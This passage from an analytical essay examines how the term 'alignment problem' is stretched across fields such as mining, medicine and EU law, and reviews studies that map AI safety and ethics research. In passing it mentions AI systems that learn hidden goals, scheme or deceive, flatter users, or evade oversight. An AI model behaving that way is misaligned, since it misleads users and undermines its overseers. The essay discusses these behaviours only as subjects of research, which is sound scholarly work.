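The same study warns against treating every conflict as a technical necessity, citing growing evidence that the trade-off between AI models' performance and their environmental impact comes from the industry's priorities. A mine's managers could make a similar mistake if they compared only plans A and B and never asked their engineers for one that was both cheap and clean. A narrow focus on carbon can also shift harm elsewhere, according to the study, and none of the three plans has a figure for water.

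### Aligning the economy first

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a conventional definition of alignment but argues that people must first align the economy with human wellbeing and sustainability, because AI trained in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too.

Chandramohan and Pyle wanted software that could choose between a mine's goals, but on this view the company's goals are themselves part of the problem. A mine could measure every lorry, choose plan B and still have to expand each year to satisfy its investors. The argument explains why a better objective function may not be enough, but it doesn't establish that economic reform has to come first. The company in the example could fit a fuel meter tomorrow, and a government could tax carbon without giving up economic growth.

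Other critics regard AI itself as an extractive industry. In *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that all AI models intensify the extraction of natural resources. Data centres need electricity and cooling water, and their equipment needs cobalt, nickel, lithium and other minerals, often from conflict zones with weak labour laws. A mine that uses AI to cut its emissions therefore also supports an industry that increases demand for mining. Hogan and Lepage-Richer cite a report that training GPT-3 took about 700,000 litres of fresh water, and describe partnerships between cloud companies and oil producers, such as Google Cloud's with Saudi Arabia's Aramco.

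Hogan and Lepage-Richer blame the harm done in such mines on the way people build and pay for AI, so they can condemn it without deciding whether it counts as misalignment, the point on which LaCroix and Nyrup disagreed. They also think that warnings about artificial general intelligence and threats to human survival distract governments from the damage AI does now. The phrase "the alignment problem" became established largely through such warnings, so Hogan and Lepage-Richer would probably not welcome it as a name for the environmental damage from mining.

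Hogan and Lepage-Richer's claim that AI intensifies extraction wherever people use it is too sweeping. Corrigan and Laye suggest using AI with satellite images to find illegal mines, which could reduce extraction in some places even after counting the minerals in the computers. Hogan and Lepage-Richer give no figures that would rule this out.

They are more persuasive when they write that AI's extractivism is "not an accounting problem". Plans A, B and C all involve digging up the ore, and a carbon price or fuel meter would not add the option of leaving it in the ground. The company could add that option as a fourth plan, but because it would have no operating cost and no emissions, the software would always select it unless someone also entered the metal's value.

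## What is lost and gained when the phrase moves

Chandramohan and Pyle used the phrase for a conflict between a mine's costs and its emissions, which the mine's managers could see before they bought any software. Russell had used it for a danger that people might not see until a machine acted on the wrong goal. Other fields changed the meaning in other ways, and some added elements that the early definitions lacked.

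In 2014, Russell and MIRI had in mind a machine that pursues the wrong goal and may be too capable for people to stop. The table compares ten uses of the phrase, and its last column lists what each leaves out of that idea.

| Field | What is aligned | With what | Who decides | What counts as failure | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research in 2014 (Russell, MIRI) | A machine, perhaps far more capable than people | Human values or interests | Unsettled | The machine pursues the wrong goal | Nothing (the starting point) |
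| Contract economics (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) | A reward function | The values of the designer, the user and others it affects | The parties, with law and custom filling the gaps | The machine neglects what is hard to measure | Little |
| Philosophy (Gabriel) | An AI system | Principles that people with different beliefs could accept | Everyone, by a fair procedure | The makers impose their own values | Little |
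| Christian's book | Any system that learns | What "we" want or expect | Unstated | Harmful or unexpected results | The line between a wrong goal and a disputed one |
| Language-model companies (InstructGPT) | A model's answers | Users' intentions, as raters judge them | The company | Raters find answers untrue, harmful or unhelpful | What the model is trying to do |
| Human-computer interaction (Shen and colleagues) | Machines and people | The values of everyone affected | Everyone affected, by a method left open | Unclear on the human side | A fixed human target |
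| Systems engineering (Tallam) | Anything with an intended goal | That goal | Whoever intended it | Behaviour that departs from the goal | A machine that learns or optimises |
| Medicine (Yu and colleagues) | Advice from an AI system | The patient's values | Mainly the patient | Advice based on someone else's priorities | A machine with a goal of its own |
| EU law | General-purpose models | "Human intent" | Unstated | Problems of control | Values, since people can intend harm |
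| Mining (Chandramohan and Pyle) | Planning software | The company's choice between cost and emissions | Experts, starting with production | The software favours the wrong aim | A wrong goal that nobody has noticed |

The column on who decides has the most gaps. Writers can easily leave this out, because "aligned with human values" sounds complete without it.

### Mistakes nobody has noticed

A manager who knows that two goals conflict can compare the figures and choose. But if she doesn't know that her software's score leaves something out, a good score will only reassure her. Using the phrase for known trade-offs directs attention to conflicts people can already see. In the example of the three mining plans, a careful debate about cost and emissions would not have revealed that nobody had measured the lorries' fuel.

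A defender of the business use could reply that it is close to the earliest version of the problem. In Shapiro and Schachter's 2002 account, the user knew what she wanted but had difficulty getting it into a machine that could not perceive it. They began with the principal-agent problem, as a business scholar might, and their account doesn't depend on a hidden error. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks businesses have no right to the phrase. But their user had settled how much she valued each result, which the mining company had not, and the business use still leaves out Russell's warning.

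### Systems that learn a different goal

Designers can write the right objective and still train a system that pursues another one. Most uses of the phrase outside AI research leave out this possibility. Often the omission doesn't matter, because a program that compares mining plans by a formula has not learned a goal, and neither had the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It matters more in medicine and design, where many systems have learned from data and evaluators look mainly at the systems' recommendations.

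AI researchers also pay this possibility less attention than its reputation suggests. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 papers on AI safety, a category that includes alignment. Only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Far more were about the internal workings of models (761), attacks that test their defences (422) or alignment training (398).

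These counts understate the interest in hidden goals, since someone may study a model's inner workings to find one. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Even so, a newcomer who learned what alignment means from conference papers would seldom read about a system that hides its goals.

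### Danger that grows with capability

Russell's argument implies that a faulty objective becomes more dangerous as the machine gets better at pursuing it. Someone who uses "aligned" to mean "does the task reliably" would expect a more capable system to be less dangerous, since it makes fewer mistakes.

Jha and colleagues show how this affects the choice of research. Chatbots tend to flatter people and agree with their theories. Researchers who fear that humanity will gradually lose influence to AI have a reason to reduce this flattery, because it can isolate people in their own opinions. But a chatbot needs good information to contradict someone well, so this work raises the same worry about AI evading oversight as work to reduce invented facts. Contradicting users could also give the chatbot's makers more power to overrule what people believe.

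Even a weak system can be dangerous. The short equation for kidney function could delay transplants because so many hospitals relied on it. Russell wrote that the problem would need solving even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. A field therefore loses little by applying the phrase to a weak system, but it loses a good deal if it assumes that a stronger version will be safer. Mining software that compares thousands of plans, for example, is more likely than software that compares three to find one like plan C, whose lorries go unmeasured.

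### Choosing a goal and getting a system to follow it

If a company uses "the alignment problem" both for fitting a fuel meter and for deciding how much dust a village should accept, it may give both jobs to an engineer.

The best reply is that people disagreed about the goal from the start. Soares and Fallenstein had not settled whose preferences a machine should learn, and Gabriel doubted that engineers could leave the choice of values until later. But Gabriel gave the technical and normative parts of the problem separate names. People need to know when their disagreement is about a goal, or they will keep asking for better software.

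AI researchers often blur the distinction too. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025, all concerned with how AI should behave in society. Annotators used the titles and abstracts to label what was to be aligned in each paper, and their most common label was "underspecified". Some of these papers may have been clearer in the main text, but papers with this social focus are where a reader would most expect to find an answer.

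They also found that researchers often treat values as another behaviour to produce, when values are supposed to be the reason for preferring one behaviour to another. They ask authors to specify which behaviour they want, which values, norms or moral judgements make it desirable, what method they use, and what theory justifies these choices. For a mine, the behaviour might be "choose plans that raise less dust". The company would have to say whether its reason was the law, a promise to the village or its own view of what is right.

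This is the most serious of the losses because it leads people to choose the wrong remedy. It is also easy to avoid. Korinek and Balwit use just two adjectives, "direct" and "social", to distinguish a system that fails its owner from one that serves its owner at other people's expense.

### Who said what

Chandramohan and Pyle wrongly credited the phrase to Christian, and people much closer to the subject have made similar errors. Soares and Yudkowsky credited it to a paper that doesn't contain it. Jha and colleagues describe *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) as a study of citations, but Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship and explained why they didn't use citations.

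An engineer can use the phrase without knowing who coined it, but if she thinks it began with a book in 2020, she has less reason to look for Shapiro and Schachter's paper. Their method starts from one user's ratings and a machine with few possible actions, so it may suit a mine better than much of the later research.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured how closely researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, who both say that AI should match human values, are connected through co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher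 and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

The separation is real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it, because 51% of these authors had used keywords from both sides and counted as "mixed". Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two sides. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and not from the division between safety and ethics.

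Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers on ethics and 1,780 on safety, and used a language model to score how seriously each one discussed the other field and how far it combined the two. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". They also scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher agreement is not an independent check. Disengagement is also often reasonable, since someone who writes about medical privacy has no need to discuss an AI takeover.

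Among the exceptions, 59 papers tried to join the two fields' concerns, and 18 of these dealt with moral reasoning and 15 with learning rewards from people. Another 32 papers attacked the other side's position, with 10 dealing with moral reasoning and 12 with learning rewards. Each topic appeared in only about 10% of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that value alignment is where the fields meet most directly. Some researchers use safety methods to work on whose values a system should follow, while others deny that anyone can combine such disputed values into a single target.

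Silva and Oduro found that the two sides also describe harm differently. Typical words in safety abstracts refer to what a model does ("attacks", "outputs"), while those in ethics abstracts refer to people ("groups") or to how a system treats them ("bias", "fairness"). Only 11.3% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which usually placed research on social bias under ethics. They also defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who had included research on robustness and explainability.

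None of these studies asked what researchers mean by "alignment", so they can't show that a shared word misleads anyone.

### Conceptual stretching

Political scientists faced a similar problem with words such as "democracy" when they began to compare many more countries. Giovanni Sartori's *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970) gave the best-known account of this problem, called conceptual stretching, in which scholars apply a term to more cases by losing part of its meaning. Mair (2008) explains that a concept must have fewer defining features if it is to cover more cases. Scholars can extend a term properly by deciding which features to give up. If they apply it to new cases without deciding, readers can't tell what the term still requires.

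Suppose the alignment problem has four features: a machine, an objective it pursues, a person whose aims the objective should capture, and a mismatch between the aims and the objective. In 2022, LaCroix explicitly dropped the machine from the concept, so that it could also apply to a customer and a grocer.

Chandramohan and Pyle dropped the mismatch without mentioning it. A company that has not chosen between cost and emissions has no settled aim that its software could fail to meet. They stretched the phrase by keeping it anyway, since it still suggests that the machine might go wrong. Tallam did the same on a smaller scale. His general definition of alignment is openly broad, but he then described MCAS as if it had learned the wrong goal.

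Sartori's account fits less well when a phrase had no clear meaning to stretch, and Russell had not defined this one. Some concepts also work without a feature that all their cases share. Football, chess and patience are all games, but it is hard to find something they have in common that other activities lack. If alignment is like this, the concept can lose a feature and still work. But its cases must still overlap enough, and a known conflict between cost and emissions shares little with Russell's worry beyond a machine and a hard choice of objective.

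### Boundary objects

A loose term can also help people to work together. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum's director wanted to advance evolutionary theory, while its amateur collectors cared about conservation or hoped to make money, according to the online account *Boundary Objects*. Star and Griesemer argue that they could cooperate because they had standard methods and "boundary objects", which each group could adapt to its own needs while everyone still recognised them as the same thing. One of the four types they list is the standardised form, on which a collector could record where he had caught an animal without knowing or caring what the director would do with the information.

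Later scholars applied the idea of a boundary object to almost anything with a flexible meaning. Star objected in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object", 2010). She pointed out that the original account also required arrangements for shared work, and movement back and forth between a loose common version of the object and more precise versions for particular uses.

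The UK's Alignment Project passes this test fairly well. Its loose description attracts researchers from different fields, each applicant has to write a precise proposal, and the fund's reviewers and budget connect them. The mining paper fails the test, because there is no sign of collaboration with alignment researchers. Safety and ethics researchers are somewhere in between, because they share value alignment as a subject but few of them work on it together.

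Star and Griesemer also contrasted boundary objects with other ways of handling conflicting interests, including coercion and silencing. *Boundary Objects* takes this to imply that boundary objects let groups deal with one another more equally. If so, a company that defines "aligned" for its chatbot and gives its users no say in the definition has not created a boundary object.

### The empty signifier

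Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, took a harsher view of the word's vagueness. They borrowed "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that rally people because each group can supply its own meaning. Laclau thought this vagueness helps keep the powerful in power. Kirk and colleagues list writers who want AI aligned with people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions, expectations or goals. Hardly anyone objects to such aims in principle, and "alignment" can stay vague until somebody has to collect data. Then the designers must decide which qualities matter, what to tell the raters and whose values to use.

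Their remedy is for designers to be open about two choices. One is whether to ask about quality in general or about named qualities such as honesty. The other is whether raters should follow a single definition or use their own. For people comparing two answers from a flight assistant, the options might look like this:

| | General quality | Named quality |
|---|---|---|
| One definition for all raters | "Which answer is better?", with two pages on what makes an answer good | "Which answer is more honest?", with rules for difficult cases |
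| Each rater's own definition | "Which answer do you prefer?" | "Which answer seems more honest to you?" |

Suppose three out of five raters consider answer A more honest than answer B. A designer who wants one standard records A and treats the other two raters as mistaken, while one who wants to know what people think records the three-to-two split. Kirk and colleagues found both attitudes on one page of a paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who called the evaluation of summaries subjective and then discussed averaging away the "noise" in people's judgements.

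Asking raters about general quality can reveal problems that the designer had not thought of. But their judgments don't show why they prefer something, and they may simply favour the longer response.

A mine could use the same approach. The company could set a dust limit and measure against it, or ask the villagers how much dust they would accept and record their disagreements. Kirk and colleagues advise designers to choose according to their purpose, but this doesn't settle who should set the purpose. Their approach also can't help with Christiano's question of what a system is trying to do.

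"Empty" is too strong a word for some uses of the phrase. The EU's recital gives "alignment with human intent" enough content to distinguish it from misuse and discrimination. The criticism fits better when a minister promises technology that behaves "in our interests", or when applied to the many abstracts that Dönmez and Falenska labelled "underspecified". Chandramohan and Pyle, writing about mining, did specify what they meant, but the name already meant something else, so Sartori's account explains their paper best.

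### What other fields add

Christiano said in 2018 that he did not know how to make "what H wants" precise. Doctors have at least two ways to ask patients what they want, the standard gamble and the time trade-off, and Chandramohan and Pyle name three groups around a mine that want different things. People in these fields know a great deal about conflicts of interest, which a definition with a single operator leaves out. They had this knowledge before they adopted the phrase, so the gain comes only if AI researchers read their work, which a shared name makes easier to find.

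Wider use also brings attention and money. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (1,213). But not all of the safety work deals with the danger Russell described.

The strongest case for the broader uses concerns power. Many technical definitions refer to "the user" or "human values" without elaborating. Silva and Oduro examined the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out the dangers that would make them act. Most cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for discrimination. Among the exceptions, Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory results in ordinary use.

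Silva and Oduro argue that the line between a catastrophe and a mere bias depends on whose harm is at stake, not on how severe it is. Their counts don't establish this, because safety researchers may leave discrimination to their colleagues in ethics, who publish on it regularly, and someone can take racism seriously and still think human extinction is worse. Roytburg and Miller describe critics of safety research who say that remote dangers draw money and talent away from people who are suffering now, and critics of ethics research who say that engineers can't act on a general call for justice.

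Engineers can sometimes act on a harm once somebody has asked who bears it. Silva and Oduro found several papers reporting that toxic-language filters and alignment training harm some of the people who use them, especially speakers of African American English. A filter's designers might see only that it scores well at removing abuse. That score is a proxy that leaves out these harms. Russell had warned of this kind of mistake in 2014, but the people who noticed it here published their findings as ethics.
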